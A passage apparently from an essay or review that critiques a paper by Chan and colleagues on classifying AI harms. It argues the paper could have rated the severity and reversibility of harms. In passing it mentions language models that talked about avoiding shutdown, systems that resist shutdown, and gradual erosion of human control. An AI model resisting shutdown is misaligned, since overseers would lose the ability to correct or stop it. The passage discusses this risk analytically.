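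Chan and colleagues could fairly reply that stronger language would have gone beyond their evidence, which in 2023 included language models that only talked about avoiding shutdown. A slow loss of control can still be severe, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* argues about accumulating failures in general. Chin and colleagues also examine how AI might gradually erode humanity's control.

The paper could have stayed cautious about likelihood and still described how severe each class of harm might become and whether people could reverse it. Readers would then have seen that a rent-setting algorithm and a system that resists shutdown can belong in the same classification without being equally dangerous.
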